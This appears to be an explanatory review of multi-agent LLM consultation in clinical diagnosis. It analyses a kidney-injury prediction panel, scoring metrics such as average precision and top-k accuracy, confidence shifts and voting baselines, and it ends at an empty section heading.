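# Consultation between LLM agents in clinical diagnosis: whether it improves accuracy and when to stop

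## What is a consultation round, and how is a panel's diagnosis scored?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Given a patient's record, it can write a diagnosis and the reasons for it. An LLM agent is an LLM with its instructions and any tools it may use, and a panel is a group of agents that all assess the same patient. In a consultation, the agents first answer alone, then read one another's diagnoses and reasoning, and may revise their own.

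The idea of a consultation round comes from hospitals. In *AKIBoards*, Gordon, Petousis and colleagues (2025) built a panel to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and modelled its exchanges on ward rounds, where students, residents and senior physicians discuss a patient together. They expected weaker members to gain knowledge from stronger ones. But members may instead defer to the majority or to the most confident member, as happens in human committees. It is therefore unclear whether the exchange makes the diagnosis more accurate or only makes the agents agree. It is also unclear when to stop, which matters because every round takes time and computing. Most of the evidence comes from outside live care. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agent systems, including panels that imitate multidisciplinary consultation,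 and found that the studies relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulated settings, past records and small expert evaluations.

### One patient, two rounds

In an invented example, three agents get the same record for a 70-year-old woman who had a hip operation two days ago. They must predict whether she will develop acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. Her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, has risen slightly but is still in the normal range. She passed little urine overnight, and she is taking ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys.

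In round 0, each agent writes an independent assessment. Agent A answers no because the creatinine is normal. Agent B answers yes because it gives more weight to the combination of low urine output and ibuprofen than to the normal creatinine. Agent C answers no. It attributes the low urine output to not drinking after surgery and does not mention the ibuprofen. The system then pools the answers, which means it combines them by a fixed rule. Here the rule is a majority vote, so the panel's round 0 diagnosis is no, by two to one.

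In round 1, each agent gets the record again, along with the other two agents' diagnoses and reasoning, and is told to keep or revise its own diagnosis. Agent C reads about the ibuprofen in B's assessment and changes its answer to yes. A and B keep their answers. The system pools the three answers again, and the result is now yes, by two to one. A round 2 would repeat the exchange with the revised assessments.

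If the woman does develop the injury, the exchange rescued a correct minority. But B could just as well have changed its answer after reading two assessments that stressed the normal creatinine. The panel would then have reached a false consensus, unanimous but wrong, with more agreement than the panel that judged her case correctly.

Consultation rounds differ between published systems. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), five agents answer alone and then revise after reading the others' answers, confidence scores and evidence. The paper numbers these steps 1 and 2, whereas Gordon and colleagues count from 0. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), specialist agents read their colleagues' latest diagnoses and a summary of the discussion, answer any questions addressed to them,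 and then justify keeping or changing their own diagnosis. If a majority agrees on a diagnosis, it becomes the panel's answer. If there is no majority by the last round, a separate judge agent chooses.

*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) departs further from this scheme. Its three doctor agents speak in turn, and each reads the whole conversation so far, so only the first speaker ever answers without seeing a colleague's list. Such a panel has no round 0, and readers cannot tell from its transcripts what the three agents would have concluded separately.

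### Other things called rounds or panels

"Rounds" can also refer to an agent's exchanges with a patient. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), the doctor agent talks with a simulated patient for 10 rounds and then, if it chooses, with a specialist agent for up to five. Talking with the patient brings in new facts, so a better diagnosis afterward may only reflect a fuller history. The patient's record doesn't change during a consultation round, so only the agents' opinions can change.

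A single model can also play several doctors in one conversation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) combines this with questioning. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts from a short summary of a difficult published case and asks for history and test results. One model plays five physicians, each with a different job: ranking the hypotheses, picking tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, watching the costs and checking the output. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 85.5% in the most accurate configuration. Nori and colleagues attribute the gain to a mixture of role play, cost estimates and combining several model responses, so it is weak evidence about consultation itself. There is also no independent assessment to go back to, because the model writes the second physician's opinion with the first one's already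 on the page. The five agents of Ji and colleagues gave independent first answers even though they all ran on the same model, because they ran in separate requests and none saw another's answer before the revision step.

### Better than what?

"Consultation improves accuracy" can mean that the panel is more accurate than one agent working alone, than its own best member, or than the pooled independent answers of the same agents.

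A single agent is the easiest baseline for a panel to beat, because a vote over several attempts can be more accurate than one attempt even if no agent reads another's work. Ji and colleagues list extra sampling, interaction between agents and the rule for selecting the final answer as separate possible sources of an apparent gain.

The best member matters because a hospital could simply run that one. Yuan and colleagues tested a panel of three different vendors' models on 165 published case reports, and it put the right diagnosis first in 36.36% of them. Its members alone managed 32.12%, 20.00% and 19.39%. Measured against the average member the panel gained more than 12 points, but against the best it gained about four, or seven patients. (Whoever makes this comparison should also pick the best agent on other cases beforehand, since picking it on the test cases flatters it.)

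Only the comparison with pooled independent answers isolates the effect of consultation, because the agents, records, round 0 answers and voting rule are all the same. The two scores differ only because the agents read each other's responses and revised their own. Ji and colleagues also changed the selection rule: a judge model chose the consulting panel's final answer, while a majority vote chose the answer for agents that had no contact. A consulting panel also makes more model calls, so some studies use a compute-matched comparison, in which the rival method may use as many calls or tokens.

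Whether consultation appears to improve accuracy can depend on the baseline. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested several methods on 2,000 hospital notes. Each method had to pick the patient's discharge diagnoses from a list that also included wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of patients for whom each method got the whole set right. MedAgents is a multi-agent framework whose agents have fixed medical specialties. The majority vote is among agents with identical instructions.

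| Underlying model | One agent | MedAgents | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.25 | 56.70 | 66.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.60 | 65.20 | 58.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.45 | 47.22 | 58.60 |

On Llama, MedAgents scores 12 points higher than a single agent but 10 points lower than a plain vote, so whether it appears to help depends on the baseline. It scores higher than both on Gemma and lower than both on GPT-OSS. Because MedAgents also changes the agents' instructions, none of these differences isolates the effect of the agents talking to each other.

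### Scoring a yes-or-no diagnosis

Suppose a hospital runs the panel on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom go on to develop the injury. The prevalence, the share of patients with the condition, is 100/1,000 = 0.10. In round 0 the panel flags 150 patients, 60 of whom develop the injury. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 60/150 = 0.40. Recall, which clinicians usually call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the panel flags, 60/100 = 0.60.

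Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide here. The panel is right about 60 patients with the injury and 810 without it, an accuracy of 87%. A program that flagged nobody would reach 90% and miss every case. The further prevalence falls below one half, the easier it becomes to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). In a 20-case example from *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), a classifier has an accuracy of 0.6 whether 10 of the cases are positive or only five, but its precision is 0.6 with 10 positives and 0.33 with five.

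Average precision (AP) puts precision and recall into one number. It starts from a ranking. If an agent gives every patient a risk score, an evaluator can lower the threshold for flagging one step at a time, from the highest score down, and note precision and recall at each step. The definition in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a software library for machine learning, is

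AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at step n, and recall starts from zero. Each precision counts in proportion to the recall gained at that step. The library's own example has four cases with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.1, of which the first and third are positive. The first step finds half the positives at a precision of 1, and the third finds the other half at a precision of 2/3. The remaining steps find no positives and add nothing, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83.

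A panel that answers only yes or no leaves just two steps. Flagging the patients with a yes gives the panel's recall and precision. Lowering the threshold again flags everyone, which takes recall to 1 and precision down to the prevalence. The sum becomes

AP = precision × recall + (1 − recall) × prevalence

and for the invented panel it comes to 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.28.

The same formula can be rewritten as prevalence + recall × (precision − prevalence). A predictor that flags nobody has a recall of zero. One that flags everybody has a precision equal to the prevalence, and one that flags at random has the same precision on average. All three therefore score the prevalence, here 0.10. In the kidney injury data of Gordon and colleagues, an agent that flagged no patients scored 0.131, so about 13% of the patients had the injury. An AP is hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence,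 because 0.28 is nearly three times what guessing would score when the prevalence is 0.10, but worse than guessing when it is 0.30.

AP avoids accuracy's main fault, but critics object that it doesn't account for how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that in a second round of the invented example, the panel consults and then flags 200 patients, 70 of whom have the condition. It has found 10 more cases than before and raised 40 more false alarms. Precision is now 0.35, recall is 0.70, and AP falls from 0.28 to 0.275. Whether the panel got worse depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

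Van Calster and colleagues object to the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates, because it ignores patients whom a model correctly does not flag, changes with prevalence, and has no clear interpretation. They prefer AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. They also recommend checking that predicted risks match observed ones, plotting the predicted risks in patients with and without the condition, and reporting a measure such as net benefit. Net benefit is the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives, with the weight set by how many false alarms clinicians would accept per case found. In the round in which the invented panel's AP fell, its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.78, and its net benefit rose from 0.050 to 0.056 if clinicians would accept nine false alarms per case found.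 The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same recommendations.

Saito and Rehmsmeier disagree, arguing that the ROC plot, on which AUROC is based, can look deceptively good when a condition is rare, while precision directly estimates the share of flags that are correct. The complaint about prevalence matters much less when comparing two rounds on the same patients, because the prevalence is the same in both. The complaint about costs still matters, and it applies to any rule that ends the rounds when AP stops rising enough, such as the one Gordon and colleagues used.

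### Scoring a ranked list

Often the question is open-ended, so agents produce a ranked list of candidate diagnoses and evaluators check where the correct one ranks. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* reports top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis appears in the first one, five or ten places. Other papers, including *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026), call the same measure Recall@1 or Recall@5, which is a different use of "recall" from the one above. The measure doesn't penalize wrong entries, so a longer list can raise the score but not lower it.

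Top-1 and top-10 scores can rank systems differently. On Yuan and colleagues' rare-disease cases, a panel of three o4-mini agents put the correct diagnosis first slightly more often than one o4-mini alone (32.73% against 31.81%), but had it in the top ten slightly less often (52.33% against 53.07%). Those gaps are too small to rely on. The choice of cut-off had a larger effect in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of very rare diseases, where none of the eight small models could reach one performance target on their first diagnosis, but four could on their top five. The top-5 score is arguably closer to how such a system would help a clinician, who reads the whole list, while top-1 is the relevant score for a system that acts on its first answer.

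Scoring also requires deciding whether "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*" matches "bacterial endocarditis". Most of these studies use another language model as the judge. Nori and colleagues checked theirs against physicians and found strong agreement. Yuan and colleagues found that discussion often pushed their agents toward very specific diagnoses, some of which the judge model marked wrong. In one such case, the reference answer was primary Sjögren's syndrome, an autoimmune disease. The agents had added that it had transformed into lymphoma, and a physician found that the patient's night sweats supported this. A physician then rechecked all 88 cases in that set. Without such a check, a panel can appear to get worse after a round that only made its diagnoses more specific.

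## What happened when three agents consulted about acute kidney injury?

The kidney injury study by Gordon and colleagues, accepted in 2025 by a workshop of the AAMAS conference on multiagent systems, is a small proof of concept. Three models assessed about 2,000 patients and consulted once. The study is still worth reading closely because it gives scores for every agent and several voting rules both before and after the consultation. Comparing these scores isolates the effect of consultation.

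In the main condition, the study's headline average precision (AP) rose from 0.161 to 0.195 after one round of consultation, while the score for a plain majority vote of the same three agents fell from 0.202 to 0.190. Most of this difference comes from how the headline score treats one agent that had failed almost completely in round 0.

### The patients and the agents

The data come from MIMIC-III, a free database of deidentified critical-care records. Gordon and colleagues trained the models on 9,176 patients, validated them on 1,966 and tested them on 1,967. The task was to predict the injury 48 hours before onset. They refer to an earlier paper for the definition of the injury, *Automated Dynamic Bayesian Networks for Predicting Acute Kidney Injury Before Onset* (Gordon, Petousis and colleagues, 2023). That paper counted a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or a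 larger relative rise within a week in a patient whose kidneys already filtered poorly.

The agents read a list of short statements that a program had generated from each patient's laboratory values, not doctors' notes. The program replaced each value with a bin number, so "hemoglobin is 2" means that the patient's hemoglobin falls in the second-lowest bin. All three agents got the same list, so in the exchange they could only offer one another different interpretations of the same few numbers.

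The three agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (32 billion). Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned each model, training it further on data from the 9,176 patients in the training set.

They also gave the agents a "global structure". To build it, they ranked the ten most informative bins using SHAP, which measures how much each input contributes to a prediction model's output. A template then turned the ranking into ten plain sentences covering six laboratory measures. According to the first, being in the lowest bin for estimated filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys clear the blood, is the most important feature and carries the highest risk. Low calcium ranks third and high urea nitrogen fourth.

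The study compares four panels of fine-tuned models. The main panel had the structure alone, another had both the structure and retrieval, a third had only retrieval, and the fourth had neither. Retrieval let an agent look up a similar patient's note from the training set.

Each agent reported a diagnosis, its reasoning and a confidence level, and could revise them in round 1. The exchange roughly doubled the median length of text per patient, from 630–937 tokens, depending on the agent, to 1,440–1,792. The median time per agent went from 11–40 seconds to 11–53. The consultation stopped after round 1 because the headline score had risen by less than the 0.040 that the stopping rule required.

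### Four ways of counting three votes

The first rule is a plain majority vote. The precision-weighted vote gives more weight to agents whose flags are more often correct, and it flags a patient only if the weighted yes votes reach a threshold of 0.75. The recall-weighted vote gives more weight to agents that find more of the cases, and its threshold is only 0.25. (A hospital would have to measure these weights on earlier patients, since it doesn't yet know who will develop the injury.)

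The headline score comes from the fourth rule, the balanced vote, which averages the scores of the precision-weighted and recall-weighted votes. Because it only averages scores, it can't be used to decide whether to flag a particular patient. A hospital could adopt either of those two votes, or the majority vote, and would then get that vote's performance.

The table gives the main condition, with round 0 before each arrow and round 1 after it.

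| Agent or vote | AP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.133 → 0.190 | 0.30 → 0.23 | 0.01 → 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.186 → 0.192 | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Qwen | 0.202 → 0.198 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.62 → 0.56 |
| Majority vote | 0.202 → 0.190 | 0.26 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Precision-weighted vote | 0.135 → 0.198 | 0.43 → 0.25 | 0.01 → 0.55 |
| Recall-weighted vote | 0.187 → 0.192 | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.72 → 0.69 |
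| Balanced (headline) | 0.161 → 0.195 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

About 258 of the 1,967 test patients (13.1%) had acute kidney injury. Even the best scores here are modest. At a precision of 0.25, three of every four positive predictions are wrong.

Llama improved from finding about 1% of the cases to finding 62%. Phi-4 barely changed. Qwen, the best agent at the start, got slightly worse because it found fewer cases at the same precision.

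The majority vote found more cases after the exchange, but its alarms became less reliable. The published rates imply that it caught roughly 10 more of the 258 cases and raised roughly 100 more false alarms. For a hospital that would accept about ten false alarms per extra case found, the benefit and harm roughly cancel out. AP and AUROC both fell, with AUROC going from 0.659 to 0.648.

### One agent's veto

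Gordon and colleagues present the rise in the headline score as a benefit of the exchange. They don't break the rise down by vote, but their figures allow it. Half of each vote's improvement counts toward the headline score, so the precision-weighted vote contributed about 0.032 of the 0.034 gain and the recall-weighted vote about 0.002. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the precision-weighted vote, which had scored barely above chance in round 0.

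The threshold of 0.75 explains why the precision-weighted vote did so badly. Suppose each agent's weight is its share of the panel's total precision. In round 0 the shares were about 39% for Llama, 28% for Phi-4 and 33% for Qwen. No two of these add up to 75%, so the panel could flag a patient only if all three agents did. Llama flagged about ten of the 1,967 patients, so the panel missed nearly every case that the other two agents had found, and the vote's recall was 0.01, the same as Llama's own.

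After the exchange, Llama flagged patients at about the same rate as the other two agents. The rule still required all three to agree, but now they often did, and recall rose to 0.55.

This account is an inference from the thresholds and published scores, and Gordon and colleagues don't offer it. It can be checked against the panel with neither structure nor retrieval. In that panel's second set of answers, Qwen had a precision of zero, so it should have carried no weight, and Llama and Phi-4 could have reached the threshold together. The precision-weighted vote should then give the same results as the majority vote, and the two do have identical precision, recall and AP.

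Dropping Llama from the panel would have removed the veto without any consultation. A rule requiring Phi-4 and Qwen to agree would then have flagged almost the same patients as the round 0 majority vote, because Llama cast so few yes votes in that round. That majority vote scored 0.202, higher than the 0.198 the precision-weighted vote reached after the exchange. It is also easy to identify an agent that misses 99% of cases by testing it on past patients before putting it on a panel.

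The other three conditions fit this explanation fairly well.

| Condition | Majority vote AP | Precision-weighted AP | Headline AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.202 → 0.190 | 0.135 → 0.198 | 0.161 → 0.195 |
| Structure and retrieval | 0.208 → 0.200 | 0.167 → 0.189 | 0.184 → 0.194 |
| Retrieval only | 0.200 → 0.195 | 0.131 → 0.178 | 0.148 → 0.180 |
| Neither | 0.131 → 0.137 | 0.131 → 0.137 | 0.138 → 0.141 |

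The headline score rose most in the two conditions where Llama flagged almost no patients or none while the other two agents were working. With structure and retrieval together, Llama began with a recall of 0.20, so it blocked fewer cases and the headline score had less to recover. The majority-vote score fell in all three of these conditions.

It rose only in the panel with neither aid, where two of the three agents initially flagged nobody, so there could be no majority for flagging any patient. After the exchange, the majority vote flagged patients with a precision of 0.143, barely above the 0.131 expected from random flagging. This was better than raising no alarms, but still not good enough for a hospital to use.

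The choice of vote also affects the study's other main conclusion, that agents need the global structure to perform competitively. The headline scores support this conclusion, since structure alone scored 0.195 and retrieval alone scored 0.180. Under a majority vote, however, the two were almost level before the exchange (0.202 for structure and 0.200 for retrieval), and retrieval was slightly ahead after it (0.195 against 0.190). The agents clearly needed some help beyond fine-tuning, but these results don't show that it had to be the structure.

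### Did the weakest agent learn anything?

Gordon and colleagues hoped that weaker agents could gain from stronger ones, and Llama's recovery is the study's best evidence for this. They call the effect knowledge distillation, a term that in machine learning usually means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. In this study, Llama received the larger models' answers only as text and was not retrained between rounds.

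Llama's final scores are consistent with copying. Its final AP of 0.190 fell between the round 0 scores of Phi-4 (0.186) and Qwen (0.202), and its precision and recall were also within its colleagues' round 0 range. An agent could have reached similar scores by ignoring the laboratory values and repeating what one colleague or the other had said about each patient, or by checking their arguments against the values and being persuaded. Distinguishing these explanations would require a record of which answers Llama changed and in which direction, or a test of whether it did any better on new patients without its colleagues' responses to read.

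Retrieval alone produced the clearest improvement in an agent that was already working. Qwen's AP rose from under 0.18 to 0.201, as its recall fell from 0.48 to 0.41 and its precision rose from 0.230 to 0.303. But these scores nearly match those of the panel's majority vote in round 0, which had a recall of 0.41, a precision of 0.30 and an AP of 0.200. Llama had flagged nobody in that condition, so the majority vote flagged only the patients that both Qwen and Phi-4 had flagged. Qwen would get the same result by withdrawing every yes that Phi-4 didn't share. If that is what happened, Phi-4's answers did give Qwen useful information, but the majority vote had already used it.

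In the main condition, the exchange also failed to reach the patients whom everyone had missed. Before it, Phi-4 or Qwen or both had flagged 72% of the patients who went on to develop the injury. After it, at least one of the three agents flagged 69%. All three now agreed on 55%. The panel had become much more unanimous about roughly the same set of cases, and some cases that one agent had caught probably dropped out altogether. (Individual patients may have moved in both directions, since these are net figures.)

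### Confidence after the exchange

Each agent reported its confidence as high, medium or low. The table shows how often confidence was high for right and wrong answers in the main condition.

| Agent | Correct yes | False alarm | Correct no | Missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% → 86% | 57% → 80% | 91% → 87% | 96% → 88% |
| Phi-4 | 64% → 97% | 42% → 91% | 59% → 94% | 46% → 89% |
| Qwen | 51% → 94% | 23% → 91% | 0% → 63% | 0% → 58% |

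Gordon and colleagues suggest that the exchange reinforced the beliefs of Phi-4 and Qwen and led Llama toward a new one. That may be right, but the exchange also made Phi-4's and Qwen's confidence less useful to clinicians, who need it to be higher when the agent is correct. Before the exchange, Phi-4 was highly confident in 64% of its correct alarms and 42% of its false ones, a gap of 22 points. Afterward, the gap was 6 points. Qwen's gap shrank from 28 points to 3.

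Their confidence also rose on missed cases. Agreement from another agent can raise an agent's confidence in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. Phi-4 went from high confidence in under half of its misses to 89%, and Qwen from none to 58%.

Llama's 100% confidence in its correct alarms in round 0 rests on about three patients. Three correct alarms and seven false ones would give both its precision of 0.30 and the 57% in the table, which would be four of the seven false alarms. After the exchange it had about 160 correct alarms, so the drop to 86% is little evidence of a change of mind. The other agents' figures have the same problem to a lesser degree, because an agent that changes its answers also changes which patients count as its misses. The percentages before and after the exchange therefore don't describe the same patients.

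Qwen may also have used the confidence scale to report the risk of injury instead of its certainty about the answer. That would explain why it reported low confidence in about nine of every ten "no" answers in round 0, whether they were right or wrong.

With retrieval, confidence no longer distinguished correct alarms from missed cases, even in round 0, when every agent that gave a reading was highly confident in all of them. After the exchange, Phi-4 and Qwen were still highly confident in 99% or 100% of both. Llama, with structure and retrieval, was highly confident in 96% of the cases it caught but only 28% of those it missed. This suggests that Llama got better at judging when it was right, but it may just have become more confident in its yes answers than in its no answers, whether or not they were correct. Gordon and colleagues give no confidence figures for false alarms or correct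 noes with retrieval, which would show which explanation is right.

### Reasoning that grew more alike

Gordon and colleagues also measured whether the agents' written reasons became more similar. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts by using a language model to match each word with its closest counterpart in the other text, then averaging the similarities. Between Llama and Phi-4, the average score rose from 0.864 to 0.919 on correctly flagged cases and from 0.846 to 0.878 on missed ones.

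The rise in similarity seems to come mostly from agents reading each other's reasoning rather than from following the same procedure. Gordon and colleagues also compared Phi-4's reasoning with that of Phi-4 agents on other panels, which it never read. On missed cases, those similarity scores barely rose, from 0.853 to 0.858 for the panel with structure and retrieval and from 0.841 to 0.843 for the panel with retrieval only.

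It is harder to tell what the similarity means, because BERTScores are high for almost any two texts on the same subject. An example on the PyPI page for *bert score*, the software that computes the measure, scores 0.96 raw but 0.76 after adjustment for the similarity that unrelated text would show. Medical conclusions can score well even when they are wrong. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Conclusions from sound evidence scored between 0.835 and 0.855 against the reference, and those from deliberately negated evidence scored between 0.840 and 0.845. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that BERTScores for medical reports were little affected by harmless rewording but didn't fall enough for clinically significant errors.

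In round 0 of the kidney study, Llama answered no for nearly every patient with the injury, while Phi-4 answered yes for two-thirds of them. The two agents therefore reached opposite diagnoses on most of the cases Llama missed, yet their reasoning still scored around 0.85 for similarity. This is probably partly because all of the agents were paraphrasing the same ten sentences about risk. In the sample that Gordon and colleagues print, three agents explain a yes for the same patient by naming low bins for laboratory values in nearly the same phrases, except that one leaves out calcium and another leaves out filtration rate.

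So the similarity data show that the agents' wording converged, but not that an agent adopted a sound argument, since copying a colleague's paragraph would raise the score at least as much. The combined score that Gordon and colleagues propose, half AP and half BERTScore, has the same limitation. For Llama and Phi-4 on correctly flagged cases, it rose from 0.513 to 0.557, and more than 60% of the rise came from increased text similarity. The score also rose on missed cases, where more agreement between the two agents should not be rewarded.

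### How much weight the study can bear

The study covers one dataset and one consultation round, and it reports neither repeated runs nor confidence intervals for its AP scores. The majority vote's fall of 0.012 could therefore be chance. The falls in the other two conditions add little evidence that the effect is real, because they come from the same models and test patients. The results suggest that one round rescued a failed agent but did not visibly improve a majority vote that already worked.

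The study also didn't compare the panel with an ordinary prediction model on the same patients. This is surprising because SHAP needs such a model to produce its ranking, and a hospital might do better by using that model directly. Gordon and colleagues (2023) got APs of 0.13 to 0.25 at 48 hours from models without an LLM, depending on the model and the day of the stay. But those patients all had chronic kidney disease and came from a Los Angeles health system, so the figures can't be compared directly with the panel's.

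Developers have since released much stronger models than these three, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. A stronger model might not fail as Llama did, which would leave consultation less room to improve the headline score. It might also produce better arguments. But newer models can still struggle with this kind of data. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-oss on MIMIC-III, including on predicting which patients would die. With retrieval in both cases, moving from one agent to several raised accuracy from 61.2% to 74.4%, but the share of deaths correctly predicted fell from 33.3% to 22.2%.

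### Better prediction and better outcomes

Even a clear gain in AP would not show that patients benefit. A recent trial of consultations by human kidney specialists shows how much predictive performance and patient benefit can differ. The trial used a machine-learning risk score that Churpek, Carey and colleagues had tested on about 500,000 admissions to six hospitals in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score* (2020). The score separated high-risk from low-risk patients well, and its alerts came nearly a day and a half before the injury.

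In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) then tested what happens when someone acts on the alert. They randomly assigned 180 patients at the University of Chicago whose score was raised but whose creatinine did not yet show an injury, 89 to an early consultation and 91 to usual care. In the consultation group, a kidney specialist saw the patient and spoke with the treating team within six hours. The advice covered fluids, blood flow to the kidneys, drugs, electrolytes, nutrition and further tests.

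The score identified high-risk patients as intended. Over the next week, 16.1% of them developed a moderate or severe injury, somewhat more than the 12% expected from the earlier validation. But the consultations brought no measurable benefit. Some degree of kidney injury developed in 42% of the early-consultation group and 36% of the usual-care group, a difference well within chance. Peak creatinine, the main outcome, did not differ significantly either. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since it could reliably detect only a reduction of 62% or more in moderate or severe injury.

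One possible reason is that the treating teams often didn't follow the advice. They fully carried out 41% of the recommendations on drugs, fluids and blood pressure support in the early group, against 68% in the usual-care group, where specialists mostly came after a problem had appeared. Or the advice may not help that early, though Churpek and colleagues point to a larger trial that gives some reason to doubt this. In BigpAK-2, 1,180 surgical patients with a warning marker in their urine received either usual care or a standard set of preventive measures, and the measures cut moderate or severe kidney injury from 22.3% to 14.4%. Staff followed the full set for 47% of the patients assigned to it and for 5% of those in usual care.

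## Does consultation beat pooling the independent answers?

In the kidney injury study, a plain majority vote scored slightly lower after the consultation than before it. Consultation looks better in most other medical studies, but many of them compare a panel of consulting agents with a single agent. When the panel is compared with a vote among agents that never read each other's work, its advantage usually shrinks, and sometimes the vote does better.

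### What a vote gains without any exchange

Suppose three agents each diagnose 70% of patients correctly and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. All three are correct for 0.7³ = 34.3% of patients, and exactly two are correct for 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. A majority vote is correct in both cases, so without any consultation it diagnoses 78.4% of patients correctly, 8.4 points more than a single agent.

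Consultation has to beat the 78.4% accuracy of a majority vote, not just the 70% accuracy of a single agent. It can improve on the vote only for the 21.6% of patients the vote gets wrong. In 18.9% of patients, one agent is right and could persuade the other two, and in the other 2.7%, all three are wrong. Consultation can also turn a correct vote into a wrong one, mainly in the 44.1% of patients for whom two agents are right and one is wrong. If the correct agent persuades the other two in a fifth of the cases where only one is right (3.8% of all patients), and a tenth of the two-to-one correct majorities are overturned (4.4%), accuracy falls to 77.8%. To break even, correct minorities would have to prevail at about 2.3 times the rate at which correct majorities are overturned.

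Consultation has to beat an even higher accuracy once compute is taken into account. One consultation round among three agents takes at least six model calls, three for first answers and three for revisions. Five independent agents of the same quality need only five calls, and their majority is right 83.7% of the time.

Real agents don't gain this much from voting, because they tend to be wrong about the same patients. If three agents always err together, the vote stays at 70%. Voting can even hurt on hard yes-or-no questions: three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time. (With many possible answers a vote can still help below 50%, as long as the wrong answers are scattered.)

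### Five agents and 2,450 medical questions

Ji and colleagues compared voting with consultation on 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a benchmark of expert-level, multiple-choice medical questions. They ran each of four protocols three times on every question, for 7,350 evaluations per protocol. All agents used the same preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The simplest protocol takes one answer. Another takes a majority vote of five independent answers. In the open committee, which is the five-agent panel described earlier, the agents revise their answers once after reading one another's work. A judge model then reads both the first and the revised answers and picks the final one. The anonymous evidence board also starts with five independent answers, but no agent sees another's work. A program collects the evidence from all five, removes who wrote it, how many agents favored each answer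 and which answer each piece of evidence supported, and gives the rest to a judge.

| Protocol | Accuracy | Token use | Difference from the vote, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.00× | −1.18 (not reported) |
| Majority vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96× | |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73× | +1.14 (0.42 to 1.90) |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07× | +0.83 (−0.05 to 1.74) |

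The committee's advantage over the vote is probably real, since its interval excludes zero, but it is small, at 1.14 points, or about 28 of 2,450 questions. The committee also used more than twice as many tokens. Ji and colleagues didn't give the vote the same number of tokens, which would have allowed roughly 11 independent answers instead of five.

Voting improved little on a single answer. All five agents used the same model at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least random, so they made many of the same errors. This made the vote easier to beat than one among more varied agents. It may also have hurt the committee, because its members had fewer different ideas to share.

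However, the agents disagreed on a fair number of questions. At least one of the five initial answers was correct on about 55% of questions. The protocols scored 13.13 to 14.38 points below that ceiling, so on about one question in seven, an agent had produced the right answer but the system gave a different one.

Some of these losses came on questions where the most common initial answer was wrong and fewer agents had the right one. A majority vote gets all such questions wrong by definition. The committee still reported the most common wrong answer on 73.25% of them, and the evidence board on 59.61%.

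The committee avoided the popular wrong answer about 27% of the time and the board about 40%. If they had chosen the right answer each time and nothing else had changed, the committee would have gained nearly four points over the vote and the board nearly six, but each gained only about one. Most of the potential gain must have been lost, either because the system moved to a different wrong answer or because it abandoned answers that the majority had right. Ji and colleagues say systems abandon correct answers because popular errors gain support as agents repeat them.

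Longer discussion didn't help. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues connected five agents in four ways. In the star layout, the other agents communicate through a central agent. In the complete layout, every agent reads every message. In the ring, each agent reads only its two neighbors' messages, and in the hierarchy, messages pass upward through intermediate agents. They ran 3,150 trials of each layout under each stopping rule.

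When trials could stop as soon as the agents agreed or had a confident enough leading answer, 90% to 95% ended after the first round. Forcing all trials through six rounds raised token use from about 8–9 times that of a single agent to 33–49 times, with no consistent gain in accuracy in any layout. Stopping early therefore doesn't seem to have cut off useful debate, because the agents had mostly settled on an answer by then, right or wrong.

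### Discussion or a better way to choose?

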